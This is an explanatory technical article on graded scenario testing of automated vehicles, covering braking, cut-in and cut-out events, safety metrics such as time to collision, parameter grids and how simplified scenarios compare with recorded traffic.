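# Graded traffic scenarios for testing automated driving: parameter grids, criticality coverage and simulator realism

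## Test events and the quantities that describe them

Scenario-based testing means putting automated vehicles through staged traffic events, on a test track or in a computer simulation, and recording how they respond. A typical event lasts a few seconds, such as a car merging closely ahead or the car in front braking hard. In a graded set, the tester repeats the same manoeuvre with different distances, speeds and braking rates, from mild versions that any competent driver would handle to severe ones where a collision may be unavoidable. The test vehicle (called the ego vehicle in much of the literature) is the one whose automated driving is being tested. The lead vehicle is the one directly ahead of it in its lane.

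### Staged events and driven distance

The obvious alternative is to drive a great many miles in ordinary traffic and count the crashes. The trouble is that the worst crashes are rare. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its own rate was no higher. If R is the probability of getting through one mile without a fatality and C is the confidence wanted, the distance in miles is

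$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

which comes to 275 million miles. (The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the answer is roughly three times the 92 million miles that Americans drive per death.) A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years, and that assumes a perfect record. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same hundred cars.

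More common outcomes require far fewer test miles. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million failure-free miles would be enough for injuries and reported crashes, so driven distance is good evidence about those. But an approval authority has to decide before release, and driven distance cannot settle the question of deaths by then.

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, rejected validating vehicles by distance driven because of its cost, and proposed deliberately varying the driving situations instead. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, wrote that validation by distance becomes infeasible at Level 3 of the industry's automation scale, where the driver may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over.

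A weakness of staged events is that someone has to think of them. A list of event types that looks complete when engineers write it may have gaps by the time the vehicle is on the road. Neurohr and colleagues mention new kinds of vehicle, new traffic rules, and human drivers who change their habits once automated cars are around them, and conclude that monitoring has to continue for the vehicle's whole life. Regulators now want both kinds of evidence. The first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, call for simulation, track testing and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

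### Three events that recur

Most of the motorway work focuses on lead-vehicle braking, cut-ins and cut-outs, partly because UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, the international rules for automated lane keeping, treats these as its critical cases.

Lead-vehicle braking is the simplest test event. The test vehicle is following another car when that car suddenly slows. Because everything happens in one lane, the following distance, the two cars' speeds and the lead car's braking rate describe most of the event. It is also called "deceleration" or "car-following". In *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024) prefer "braking" because "car-following" already has a different meaning in traffic modelling.

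In a cut-in, another vehicle moves into the test vehicle's lane just ahead of it. If the other vehicle comes from an on-ramp, the event is called a merge. In the version Alms and colleagues describe, the other vehicle is slower than the test vehicle, keeps a constant speed and does not react to anything.

Sideways motion makes a cut-in hard to stage, because the intruder's sideways speed can determine whether it ends up in front of the test vehicle. Suppose the test vehicle is 40 km/h faster, the intruder starts 15 m ahead in the next lane and has to move 1.6 m sideways to be in the way, and both cars are 5 m long. If neither changes its forward speed, the formulas from Alms and colleagues give three outcomes, depending only on sideways speed. Below about 0.7 m/s, the test vehicle passes first and the intruder ends up behind it. Between 0.7 and 1.2 m/s, the cars touch side to side. Above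 1.2 m/s, the intruder gets in front, and the test vehicle has to brake to avoid hitting it from behind. A tester who wants to study emergency braking could therefore pick a sideways speed that produces no braking event.

In a cut-out, the lead vehicle leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle ahead of it. The distance to the revealed vehicle may be ample for ordinary following, but the closing speed can be very high and the test vehicle has little warning.

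### From a description to a test run

The description "a car cuts in" needs more detail before anyone can run it on a test track. Menzel and colleagues proposed three levels of detail for turning such a description into a runnable test, and the field has largely adopted their terms.

A functional scenario is a description in words, without numbers. For example, a car joins a motorway from an on-ramp, moves in ahead of the test vehicle and then brakes. The vocabulary should be consistent, so that experts discussing hazards at this stage mean the same thing by "joins" or "follows". Official bodies still use such descriptions. The French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, DGITM (2025), recommends building them for two-vehicle encounters by combining the characteristics of the two participants, then adapting the encounter to different traffic environments.

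A logical scenario replaces the verbal description with parameters and gives each one a range. A merge scenario needs at least two parameters. Merging distance is the gap in metres between the test vehicle and the merging vehicle when it enters the lane, say 5 to 25 m. Braking intensity is the deceleration of the vehicle ahead, written as a positive number, say 2 to 8 m/s². The tester can also attach a probability distribution to each range, or add conditions that link parameters, such as requiring an overtaking car to be faster than the car it overtakes. People seem to skip the conditions. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, note that OpenSCENARIO, the standard file format for these descriptions, never standardised such conditions for logical scenarios. Testers may then have to remove nonsensical combinations by hand.

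A concrete scenario has one value for every parameter, for example a merging distance of 15 m and a braking intensity of 5 m/s². Continuous ranges allow infinitely many concrete scenarios, so a tester has to choose which ones to run. Menzel and colleagues turn a chosen scenario into a test case by adding the behaviour expected of the test vehicle, for instance that it stays in its lane and does not touch the merging car.

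The term "concrete scenario" can mean either what the tester specifies before the run or what the instruments record afterwards. Neurohr and colleagues' 2025 paper separates the two. Fifteen metres and 5 m/s² specify what the merging car does, but not what the test vehicle does, because its behaviour is being tested. Two test vehicles in the same specified scenario will produce different recordings, and a quantity like the smallest gap reached is a recorded value. A table of test results that mixes specified and recorded values can be misleading.

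The same paper also describes the abstract scenario, a level between functional and logical. The tester writes constraints ("at some moment the merging car is ahead and slowing"), and software searches for motions that satisfy them. This helps with city traffic, where listing every parameter becomes unwieldy, but isn't necessary for a set of motorway merges.

### Gap, time headway and time to collision

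Three quantities describe how the test vehicle stands relative to the vehicle ahead. The gap s is the distance from the front end of the test vehicle to the rear end of the other. Write v for the test vehicle's speed and u for the speed of the vehicle ahead. Then

$$\text{time headway} = \frac{s}{v}$$

$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{s}{v-u}, \quad \text{only if } v > u$$

Time headway is how long the test vehicle takes to reach the spot where the other vehicle's rear end is now. Time to collision is how long the two have until they touch if both keep their present speeds. (Traffic engineers often measure headway from front bumper to front bumper, which adds a car's length. With a 5 m gap that roughly doubles the figure, so it is worth checking which convention a test report uses.)

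Time to collision is the gap between two cars divided by their closing speed, so a 15 m gap closing at 5 m/s gives 3 s. When both cars travel at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and time to collision is undefined, even if the gap is only half a metre. It therefore does not measure the danger of following another car very closely at a steady 100 km/h.

Headway identifies that case as dangerous, since a 5 m gap at 100 km/h is only 0.18 s. But headway does not account for the speed of the vehicle ahead. At 100 km/h, a 15 m gap gives a headway of 0.54 s whether the vehicle ahead is travelling at 100 km/h or 60 km/h. If it is travelling at 60 km/h, the gap closes at 11.1 m/s, leaving 1.35 s before contact. Used alone, either time to collision or headway would class some dangerous situations with harmless ones. UNECE uses both in its lane-keeping rules, with a danger threshold of two seconds'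 time to collision for cut-ins and two seconds' headway for cut-outs.

Even together, the two formulas do not account for braking. Time to collision assumes that both speeds stay constant, which is false when the car ahead is making an emergency stop.

### A small example grid

A grid crosses chosen values of several parameters, called levels, and each combination is a cell. One small grid makes a convenient worked example; it comes from a driving-simulator experiment by He, Stapel and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*. All cars travel at 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s. A car merges 5, 15 or 25 m ahead of the test vehicle and then brakes at 2, 5 or 8 m/s² until it has slowed to 60 km/h. Three distances times three braking intensities make nine cells. The headways at the start are 0.18, 0.54 and 0.90 s. (In the simulator a car further ahead braked first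 and the merging car slowed in response. The worked example leaves that extra car out.)

Since every car starts at the same speed, time to collision is undefined at the start of all nine cells. At that moment only headway differs between cells, and only because of distance. Half a second later, before the test vehicle has responded, braking at 2 m/s² in the 5 m row leaves a gap of 4.75 m closing at 1 m/s, so time to collision is 4.75 s. Braking at 8 m/s² leaves a gap of 4 m closing at 4 m/s, so time to collision is 1 s. The headways are still similar, at 0.17 and 0.14 s.

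Gentle braking also lasts much longer. Slowing from 100 to 60 km/h takes 5.6 s at 2 m/s², 2.2 s at 5 m/s² and 1.4 s at 8 m/s².

The number of events in a grid grows quickly as parameters are added. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) used the same distances and braking intensities and added cruising speeds of 80, 100 and 120 km/h, for a total of 27 merging events.

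### What the test set is for

Whether nine cells like these are a good choice depends on what the tester wants to find out. Common purposes are deciding whether a vehicle passes, estimating how often it would crash, and measuring how people respond to it, and each favors a different design.

The tester needs a pass/fail criterion for every cell before the first run. "No collisions" is too simple, because the severe end of a grid may include cells where no driver could avoid one. A common solution is a reference driver model, a formula for how a careful human would drive. If the modelled driver avoids the collision, the test vehicle must avoid it too. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a publication of the European Commission's research centre, discusses two such models for three types of motorway event. Under this rule, the informative tests are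 those near the boundary between preventable and unpreventable collisions. Very mild cells add little, since nearly every vehicle will pass them.

How much weight such verdicts should carry is debatable. According to a session record reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the UN vehicle forum in March 2026 that the new rules for automated driving rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, and more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (the documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitoring in service.

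Estimating crash frequency requires data on exposure, which is how often an event with given parameter values occurs in real traffic. A parameter grid alone does not include this. Suppose the test vehicle collides only in the cell with 5 m and 8 m/s². That is one cell in nine, or 11 per cent of the grid, but the share of merges that end in a crash depends on how often those values occur in traffic, which might be once in a thousand merges or once in ten million.

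Neurohr and colleagues' 2020 paper describes two ways of choosing test events. The first draws events at the frequencies found in traffic, which keeps the link to real crash rates but uses most of the runs on uneventful driving. The second deliberately searches for critical cases. It finds failures much faster, but the share of tests that fail then depends on how hard the tester searched. That share can be converted to a crash rate only if the tester reweights the results by the frequencies found in traffic.

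He and colleagues built the example grid for the third purpose, measuring how people respond. They wanted to know how dangerous each event felt to someone sitting in the car and how far that person trusted the automation afterwards. Collisions are a problem in such a study because they change how the participant judges everything that follows. The mild cells, which an approval test could drop, are essential because participants need calm events to compare with the frightening ones. Order and repetition matter too, so He and colleagues shuffled the events and showed each one twice. Evenly spaced levels, with every cell appearing equally often, suit this purpose. Someone using the grid to approve a vehicle should probably move the levels closer to the boundary beyond which collisions can't be prevented. Predicting crashes from the grid would require traffic data to interpret the nine results.

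## Choosing which features of a manoeuvre to vary

Each cell of the example grid describes a merge with two numbers, merging distance and braking intensity. A recording of a real merge gives every nearby vehicle's position many times a second. To build a grid, a tester has to reduce the recording to a few numbers, a step engineers call parameterisation. The tester then has to make assumptions about whatever the numbers leave out, and a poor assumption can let a system pass a test it would otherwise fail.

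### From a recording to a few numbers

*Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric* (De Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022) uses 53 numbers to describe each braking event: the lead vehicle's acceleration at 50 moments, its starting speed, the starting headway and the event's duration. It uses 103 for each cut-in, because the intruding vehicle's speed and sideways position both change over time. A grid with three levels for each of the 53 numbers would have about 2 × 10²⁵ cells.

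The usual remedy is to assume that the motion has a simple shape that a few numbers fully determine. UNECE's lane-keeping rules list the starting speeds and distances, the sideways speed of a vehicle changing lanes, and the maximum deceleration and jerk (how quickly the braking builds up) of a braking vehicle. Many test sets use fewer parameters than this.

A common shortcut is to assume that a vehicle keeps a constant speed after it cuts in. In the example grid, the gap closes only because the merging car brakes, so this assumption would reduce the nine cells to three, with no braking to respond to. The assumption is less drastic when the merging car is already slower, but it still leaves out cases where a driver squeezes in behind a lorry and then has to brake.

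Another shortcut is to treat the lane change as instantaneous. A car moving sideways at 1 m/s takes 3.5 s to cross a lane 3.5 m wide, and for much of that time a test vehicle could detect the movement and start to slow. An instantaneous lane change removes that time. The UNECE version includes the crossing, but as Alms and colleagues point out, the sideways speed jumps from zero to its set value.

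The standard simplification for braking is constant deceleration. Suppose two lead vehicles both slow from 100 to 60 km/h in 4 s, an average of 2.8 m/s². One brakes evenly, while the other brakes at 8 m/s² for the first second and at about 1 m/s² for the remaining three. The simplification gives both events the same parameters, but the vehicle that brakes hard at the start covers 10 m less ground, which shortens the gap to the vehicle behind by the same amount.

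### Letting the recordings choose the parameters

De Gelder and colleagues wanted to avoid guessing the shape in advance. They used singular value decomposition, a standard piece of matrix algebra that finds the ways in which a set of recordings vary together. It starts from the average event and looks for the single pattern of departures from the average that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. Then it looks for the pattern that accounts for most of what remains, and so on. Any recorded event is approximately the average plus some amount of each pattern:

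$$x \approx \mu + a_1u_1 + a_2u_2 + \dots + a_du_d$$

Here x is the list of numbers for one event, rescaled so that the 50 accelerations together count as much as the duration. The average μ and the patterns u are the same for every event and only the amounts a differ, so with d = 4 a braking event needs four numbers instead of 53.

For example, the starting headway averaged 1.49 s across the braking events, and one unit of each of the four patterns changes it by +0.28, −0.06, +0.29 and −0.08 s. The event that required the hardest braking from the follower had 2.21, 0.30, −0.03 and 2.16 units of the patterns. Multiplying these amounts by the changes and adding the results to the average gives 1.91 s, the headway in the recording. The same four amounts also reproduce the duration, starting speed and whole deceleration curve, although less exactly.

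To decide how many patterns to keep, de Gelder and colleagues generated new events and scored their mismatch with recordings that had been held back, adding a penalty for copying the recordings used in the fit. Four patterns scored best for braking and three for cut-ins, capturing 90.4 and 84.5 per cent of the variance respectively. What is lost is mostly fine detail, so the average deceleration is kept but a brief jab at the brakes is smoothed out. Hand-picked shapes did worse. For braking, the four-pattern version had a mismatch score of 0.84, where lower is better, and no version with a fixed sinusoidal speed curve scored below 2.31. For cut-ins the difference was smaller, about 1.3 against 1.7.

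The drawback is that the amounts have no physical meaning, so a tester cannot ask a driver on a test track to produce 2.21 units of pattern one. The tester can still fix the headway at a chosen value and let everything else vary, because the headway is a weighted sum of the amounts, but the remaining axes are hard to explain to an approval authority.

Adding a parameter with three levels also triples the number of cells in the grid, whatever the parameter describes. Each added parameter increases the data needed to estimate how often each combination occurs in traffic and makes full coverage harder to reach.

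Choosing parameters by how well they reproduce recorded motion can also leave out features that affect safety. Brief, sharp braking may account for a tiny share of the variance in that motion and still determine whether two cars collide. Testers therefore need to know whether the simplified event gives the same test result as the original.

### Recorded events against their simplified versions

De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) tested this directly in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*. They selected 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 braking events from drone recordings of six places on German motorways. In every cut-in, the vehicle cutting in was noticeably slower and the headway was under 2 s. In the braking events, the lead vehicle braked at more than 2 m/s².

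None of the recorded drivers had come close to crashing, so a plain replay would have produced no collisions. De Gelder and Op den Camp therefore ran each event ten times, with starting headways from 2.0 s down to 0.2 s in steps of 0.2 s. The other vehicles moved as recorded. This gave 3,620 cut-in, 8,190 cut-out and 4,820 braking simulations for each test vehicle. They then repeated the runs with simplified versions of the same events.

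Four driver models stood in for the test vehicle. Two of them, Reg157 and CCHDM, brake only once time to collision has dropped below a threshold, while RSS and FSM respond earlier. A run failed if there was a collision, if time to collision fell below 1 s, or if the brake threat number reached 0.8. The brake threat number measures how hard it is to avoid a collision by braking. It is 0 when there is no threat, and above 1 braking can't prevent the collision. With the recorded motion, the models failed as follows.

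| Event | Driver model | Collisions | Failures on time to collision | Failures on brake threat number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in (3,620 runs) | Reg157 | 349 | 2,249 | 2,481 |
| | CCHDM | 538 | 457 | 677 |
| | RSS | 266 | 157 | 329 |
| | FSM | 387 | 205 | 476 |
| Cut-out (8,190 runs) | Reg157 | 195 | 4,623 | 4,607 |
| | CCHDM | 65 | 1,219 | 366 |
| | RSS | 21 | 94 | 65 |
| | FSM | 23 | 91 | 65 |
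| Braking (4,820 runs) | Reg157 | 2,202 | 4,819 | 4,819 |
| | CCHDM | 1,303 | 3,221 | 2,482 |
| | RSS | 6 | 26 | 20 |
| | FSM | 15 | 32 | 22 |

Three of the models collided in more cut-ins than they failed on time to collision, because the extra collisions were side impacts. The vehicle cutting in never got in front of the test vehicle, so there was no time to collision to calculate.

To compare a simplified version with the original, de Gelder and Op den Camp treated the replayed recording as the truth. A run that fails in both versions is a true positive (TP). If only the simplified run fails, it is a false alarm, or false positive (FP). If only the replay fails, the simplified version has missed a failure, which makes a false negative (FN). Recall is the share of real failures that the simplified version catches, and precision is the share of its failures that are real:

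$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

$$F_1 = 2\cdot\frac{\text{recall}\cdot\text{precision}}{\text{recall}+\text{precision}}$$

If 100 replays fail, and the simplified versions fail in 80 of those cases and in 40 others, recall is 0.80, precision is 0.67 and the F1 score is 0.73. Runs that pass in both versions don't count towards these scores, so thousands of easy events can't raise them.

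The F1 score is hard to interpret when nearly all runs fail or very few do. Every simplified version of the braking events got a perfect F1 score for Reg157 on time to collision, but 4,819 of the 4,820 replays had failed, so a simulation in which everything fails would have scored just as well. RSS collided in only six braking runs, so missing one of them lowers recall by 17 percentage points.

For cut-ins, the version closest to UNECE's uses three numbers, which are both vehicles' starting speeds and the intruder's sideways speed. Adding the intruder's average acceleration improved the match. Making the lane change instantaneous made the match much worse in most cases, because the test vehicle has less time to respond and this causes false alarms. For example, if the intruder appears 5 m ahead at 80 km/h while the test vehicle is doing 100 km/h, time to collision is 0.9 s, so the run fails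 the one-second criterion before the test vehicle has reacted. In the recording, the intruder would have been drifting across for a while, and a driver model that responds to the drift could already have been slowing. Reg157 was an exception on time to collision and brake threat number. It is so sensitive to the intruder's acceleration that the versions with acceleration did best, whether or not the lane change was instantaneous. Otherwise, singular value decomposition with four or five parameters generally gave the best results.

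**Cut-outs.** No version did well in every case. For Reg157 and CCHDM, only the two versions that kept the average accelerations of both vehicles ahead scored well, because small changes in acceleration could change the outcome. These two gave nearly the same results, although one used a gradual lane change and the other an instantaneous one. For RSS and FSM, constant speed with an instantaneous lane change scored close to zero because it missed most of the failures. One likely reason is that the lead vehicle's instant disappearance from the lane reveals the slow vehicle early, giving the test vehicle more time than it really had. Singular value decomposition with three or five parameters also did poorly here.

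**Braking.** Constant deceleration scored badly, apart from the trivially perfect scores, and so did a smooth sinusoidal profile. Their errors were mostly missed failures. De Gelder and Op den Camp don't diagnose the cause, but timing is a plausible one. The sinusoidal profile includes harder braking, with a peak 57 per cent above its average, but it is symmetrical, so the lead vehicle covers the same distance as under constant braking. Neither profile can represent a driver who brakes hard first and eases off later, which leaves the follower 10 m less room in the example above. Parameters from singular value decomposition can represent this case, at least roughly, and they scored much higher, with the best results throughout coming from five parameters.

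The earlier study settled on four parameters for braking and three for cut-ins. It used different recordings, so the parameter counts needn't match, but reproducing the pass/fail verdicts seems to take slightly more detail than reproducing the motion. For a pass/fail test set, matching the verdicts is the better basis for choosing parameters. De Gelder and Op den Camp allow for a simpler version with a lower F1 score where data are scarce or coverage matters more. They also note that recall alone might be enough for safety, though this risks failing safe vehicles.

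### Axes, triggers and fixed values

After choosing the parameters, the tester has to decide how to express them. The example grid uses distance in metres, while de Gelder and Op den Camp varied the headway in steps. The two are equivalent at a single speed, but when speed also varies, the choice changes the test. A 15 m gap is a headway of 0.68 s at 80 km/h and 0.45 s at 120 km/h, so in a grid of distances the faster cells also have shorter headways, which cause part of any apparent effect of speed. Holding headway at 0.54 s instead means a gap of 12 m at 80 km/h and 18 m at 120 km/h.

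For a braking test, headway is usually the better axis because it corresponds to the time available for a response. Distance makes more sense when the test concerns what a passenger sees through the windscreen, or when a track crew has to measure it. *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling* (Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues) describes the same difficulty for speed, since a value representative of a straight road may not be representative of a sharp bend.

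The definition of "merging distance" also needs to say when the distance is measured, because two laboratories could otherwise report a 15 m cut-in for very different events. In UNECE's model of a careful driver, a cut-in becomes perceptible once the intruder's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles measure time to collision when the intruder is more than 30 cm inside the test vehicle's lane. For a car 1.8 m wide moving sideways at 1 m/s between lanes 3.5 m wide, these moments are 0.78 s apart. If the test vehicle is 40 km/h faster and doesn't slow down, a gap of 15 m at the earlier moment shrinks to about 6 m by the later one.

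The trigger that starts the manoeuvre matters just as much. *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a simulated cut-in based on a recording in which the gap was 7 m. In the simulation the gap was about 36 m, because Apollo, the driving software under test, had slowed down when it detected the other vehicle. Labelling that run "7 m" would credit Apollo with passing a much harder test than it faced.

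Triggering the lane change when the gap reaches a set value avoids this, so every test vehicle meets the same cut-in. However, a cautious vehicle then gains no benefit from dropping back, although it would on the road, and one that keeps dropping back may never trigger the event. The gap trigger is generally preferable for a graded set, because otherwise the levels lose their meaning. Either way, the tester should record the actual gap.

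The values held fixed also affect what a grid tests. In the example grid, the merging car always slows to 60 km/h, so harder braking also ends sooner. A tester could instead fix the braking time at 2.2 s. Braking at 2 m/s² would then reduce the car's speed by only 16 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² by 63 km/h, so the hard-braking cases would end with a much slower car ahead. Both grids vary braking intensity, but their results aren't comparable. Fixing the starting speeds can also exclude cases. If the test vehicle always starts at the lead vehicle's speed, as in UNECE-style braking events, the set contains no case in which it is already closing in when the braking starts.

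### Combinations that cannot happen

Parameters that look independent may be linked by simple mechanics. In the example grid, braking intensity and final speed already determine how long the braking lasts. Adding duration as a third axis would produce contradictions, such as a car braking from 100 km/h at 8 m/s² for 5 s when it would stop after 3.5 s. De Gelder and Op den Camp dealt with this in their simulations by keeping a vehicle stationary once it stops. Without such a rule, some software would make the vehicle move backwards.

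ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of the OpenSCENARIO standard, describes a car that drives for 24 s, speeding up from 0 to 60 km/h and moving from the 50 m mark to the 250 m mark. These values are consistent with steady acceleration, which gives an average speed of 30 km/h and covers 200 m in 24 s. ASAM then keeps the 24 s but turns the speeds and positions into ranges, with a final speed of 40 to 80 km/h and a final position of 150 to 350 m, and warns that some combinations may break the laws of motion. For example, if only the end point changes, to 350 m, the car has to average 45 km/h, which it can't do while accelerating steadily from 0 to 60 km/h.

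ASAM advises writing down the dependencies between parameters as constraints, so that software can reject or repair a bad combination. Dropping a parameter is often simpler. For example, driving at 5 km/h for 2 s covers 2.8 m, so distance should be calculated from speed and duration rather than varied separately.

Some combinations are possible but useless. Birkemeyer and colleagues tested an adaptive cruise control and discarded any event in which nothing came into the sensor's view within the first 10 s, drawing new values up to 50 times to replace it. The median extra simulation effort was 1.2 per cent when they drew from the full ranges, and 14 per cent when they first divided the ranges into smaller intervals. A tester who does this should report the discards, because if mild cells are removed from the grid or replaced with more severe ones, the share of failed tests will rise for reasons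 unrelated to the vehicle.

### A replay check

De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that UNECE require manufacturers to justify their choice of parameters. The EU's rules already require evidence for such assumptions, for example from data collection, accident research or studies of realistic driving. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which amended those rules mainly to cover automated parking, left that requirement unchanged.

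A tester can produce some of this evidence with a modest number of recordings. The tester takes recorded events of the right type, reduces the starting gap until some of them become difficult, and runs the test vehicle through each one with the other vehicles moving as recorded. The tester then runs the parameterised version from the same starting gap and compares the pass/fail results. The check has to use the actual test vehicle and pass/fail criterion, since a simplification that works for one driver model can fail for another.

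Replayed vehicles don't react to the test vehicle, so a car behind may hit it if it behaves differently from the driver in the recording. Simulators with reactive traffic don't always solve this. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) shows an automated vehicle that merges earlier than it did in the recording, and in one simulator the car behind stays close to its recorded path and hits it. Such collisions should not count as failures of the test vehicle. The problem is smaller for vehicles ahead, whose drivers are less likely to be responding to what happens behind them.

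About sixty recordings are enough for a rough answer. If 59 recordings are a random sample of the relevant events and none of their verdicts changes, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the verdict would change for fewer than one in twenty of all such events. Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to miles driven without a death. Ten runs of one recording at different headways count as one recording, because they share the same motion. The sample also needs events near the boundary between pass and fail, since very mild events pass in any version.

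If verdicts do change, the direction of the change helps identify what the simplified version gets wrong. When the replay fails and the simplified version passes, the simplified version probably lacks acceleration or has braking that comes too late, and an extra parameter for this is probably worth adding. When a simplified cut-in fails but its replay passes, this suggests that the simplified lane change is too fast.

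## Setting the ranges and levels

After choosing the parameters, the tester sets a range for each one and selects the values to run within it. The example grid varies merging distance from 5 to 25 m and braking intensity from 2 to 8 m/s². The end points of these ranges can determine the result. If the test vehicle can cope with braking only up to 7 m/s², it will still get a perfect score on a grid that stops at 6 m/s².

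### Physical limits, judgement and crash records

Tyre grip puts an upper limit on braking, at roughly the friction coefficient times 9.8 m/s². The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) uses a coefficient of 1.0 in its simulations for approval under UN Regulation No. 157, and lets the lead vehicle brake at up to 1 g, or 9.8 m/s². For wet motorways it takes 0.3 as the lowest coefficient at which a car stays controllable. That would cap braking at about 2.9 m/s², so two of the three braking levels in the example grid would be impossible there. (The 0.3 applies to locked wheels, and tyres that keep turning grip rather better, but 8 m/s² still needs a coefficient of about 0.8.)

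Physical limits exclude impossible events but allow many unlikely ones, such as a car that cuts in one metre ahead and brakes at 1 g. Most test sets therefore also rely on judgement. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a fully automated vehicle to avoid a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has just cut in. This works for braking because full braking is a natural maximum. Merging distance has no natural minimum above zero, so someone has to choose one, and round values such as 5 m usually reflect such a choice.

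Crash records are useful for setting ranges because every event in them is a real failure. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) reconstructed the motion before impact in 143 crashes between passenger cars in China and removed the outliers. The remaining ranges were 9 to 16.5 m/s for the following car's speed, 5.5 to 15.5 m/s for the lead car's speed, 13.5 to 32.5 m for the distance between them, and 0.05 to 1.85 m/s² for braking intensity.

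The hardest braking in that range is gentler than the mildest level in the example grid. Emergency stops are outliers almost by definition, so trimming outliers tends to remove the events a safety tester most wants to keep. Crash records also cover situations that human drivers failed to handle. A driver looking at a phone can hit a car that is slowing gently, but an automated vehicle may handle that situation easily.

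### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

Under the UN's safety principle, automated vehicles must not cause any injury or death that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Reference driver models are used to judge what is preventable. To define what is foreseeable, Nakamura, Muslim and colleagues (2022) derived parameter ranges from recordings of ordinary traffic, and the Japanese framework uses their method for motorway cut-ins.

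The recordings come from instrumented cars and fixed cameras. A cut-in qualifies if a slower vehicle, no more than 100 m ahead and with nothing in between, moves over from the next lane in one continuous motion. Four numbers describe each event: both vehicles' speeds at the start, the gap between them at the start, and the maximum sideways speed of the vehicle cutting in.

The next step is to find out which of these numbers go together. In the Japanese data the largest speed difference depends on how fast the test vehicle is travelling, and speed difference is also correlated with the gap. Sideways speed has little to do with either. The method therefore estimates one joint distribution for speed difference Δv and gap s, another for sideways speed w, and multiplies them:

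$$P(\Delta v, s, w) \approx P(\Delta v, s)\times P(w)$$

A combination counts as reasonably foreseeable if its probability is above a chosen threshold. Suppose one cut-in in 500 has a particular speed difference and gap, and one in 50 has a particular sideways speed. The combination occurs once in 25,000 cut-ins, so a threshold of one in 10,000 would exclude it, although each part alone is above the threshold.

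This gives a region with an irregular edge, whereas separate minimum and maximum values would give a box, and the difference matters most in the corners. In *Applying Heuristics to Generate Test Cases for Automated Driving Safety Evaluation*, Stepien, Thal and colleagues (2021) analysed 229 severe cut-ins and found that the intruder's speed accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the test vehicle's speed. A grid that combined the two speeds freely would therefore contain many pairs that hardly occur.

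The threshold is a policy decision and can't be measured, because under the Japanese framework it should reflect considerations such as social acceptability. It also needs a stated bin width. Counting gaps in 1 m bins instead of 2 m bins makes every combination about half as probable, so the foreseeable region shrinks although the traffic hasn't changed. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2022) start instead from the probability of meeting events within a range, which should be less sensitive to bin width.

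Rare events are a problem for any method based on recordings. Stepien and colleagues had 2,297 cut-ins, including 2,068 from normal driving. If these were a random sample of traffic and none showed a particular dangerous combination, that combination could still occur in up to about one in 770 cut-ins (at 95 per cent confidence, by Kalra and Paddock's formula). Rarer combinations have to be taken from the tail of a fitted curve. The European Commission's rules allow for this, since parameters for critical events should cover reasonably foreseeable values, not only those already in a database.

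### Full grids

Running every cell of a grid (a full factorial design) lets the tester separate main effects from interactions. The main effect of distance is how the outcome changes with distance, averaged over all braking levels. Distance and braking interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

The example grid can show both without an experiment. The table gives the time to collision one second after the merging car starts to brake, with the test vehicle still travelling at 100 km/h.

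| Merging distance | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| 15 m | 7.0 s | 2.5 s | 1.4 s |
| 25 m | 12.0 s | 4.5 s | 2.6 s |

Whether two parameters interact depends on the outcome the tester measures. Increasing the starting distance from 5 m to 25 m raises the time to collision from 0.9 to 6.4 s, averaged over the three braking levels. The gain is 10 s under gentle braking but only 2.5 s under hard braking, so distance and braking interact strongly. They don't interact when the outcome is the remaining gap in metres, because one second of braking at 8 m/s² removes 4 m whatever the starting distance.

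Varying one parameter at a time would miss the interaction between distance and braking. The time to collision in the mildest cell is 12 s. Shortening the distance alone reduces it by 10 s, and harder braking alone reduces it by 9.4 s. Adding the two reductions predicts −7.4 s for the harshest cell, but the true value is 0.1 s.

The drawback is size. A grid with L levels of each of k parameters has

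$$N = L^k$$

cells. Three levels of four parameters make 81, which a track crew could get through in a few days. Ten levels of eight make 100 million. If each event lasts ten seconds, one simulator running in real time would need nearly 32 years.

Zhou's four parameters, in steps of 0.5 m/s, 1 m and 0.2 m/s², gave 60,480 concrete scenarios. An illustrative cut-in entry in the Japanese framework lists ten speeds for each vehicle, three times to collision, five lane-change durations and 19 accelerations, which would give 28,500 combinations. In more than half of these combinations, the vehicle cutting in starts at least as fast as the test vehicle, so the listed time to collision is impossible.

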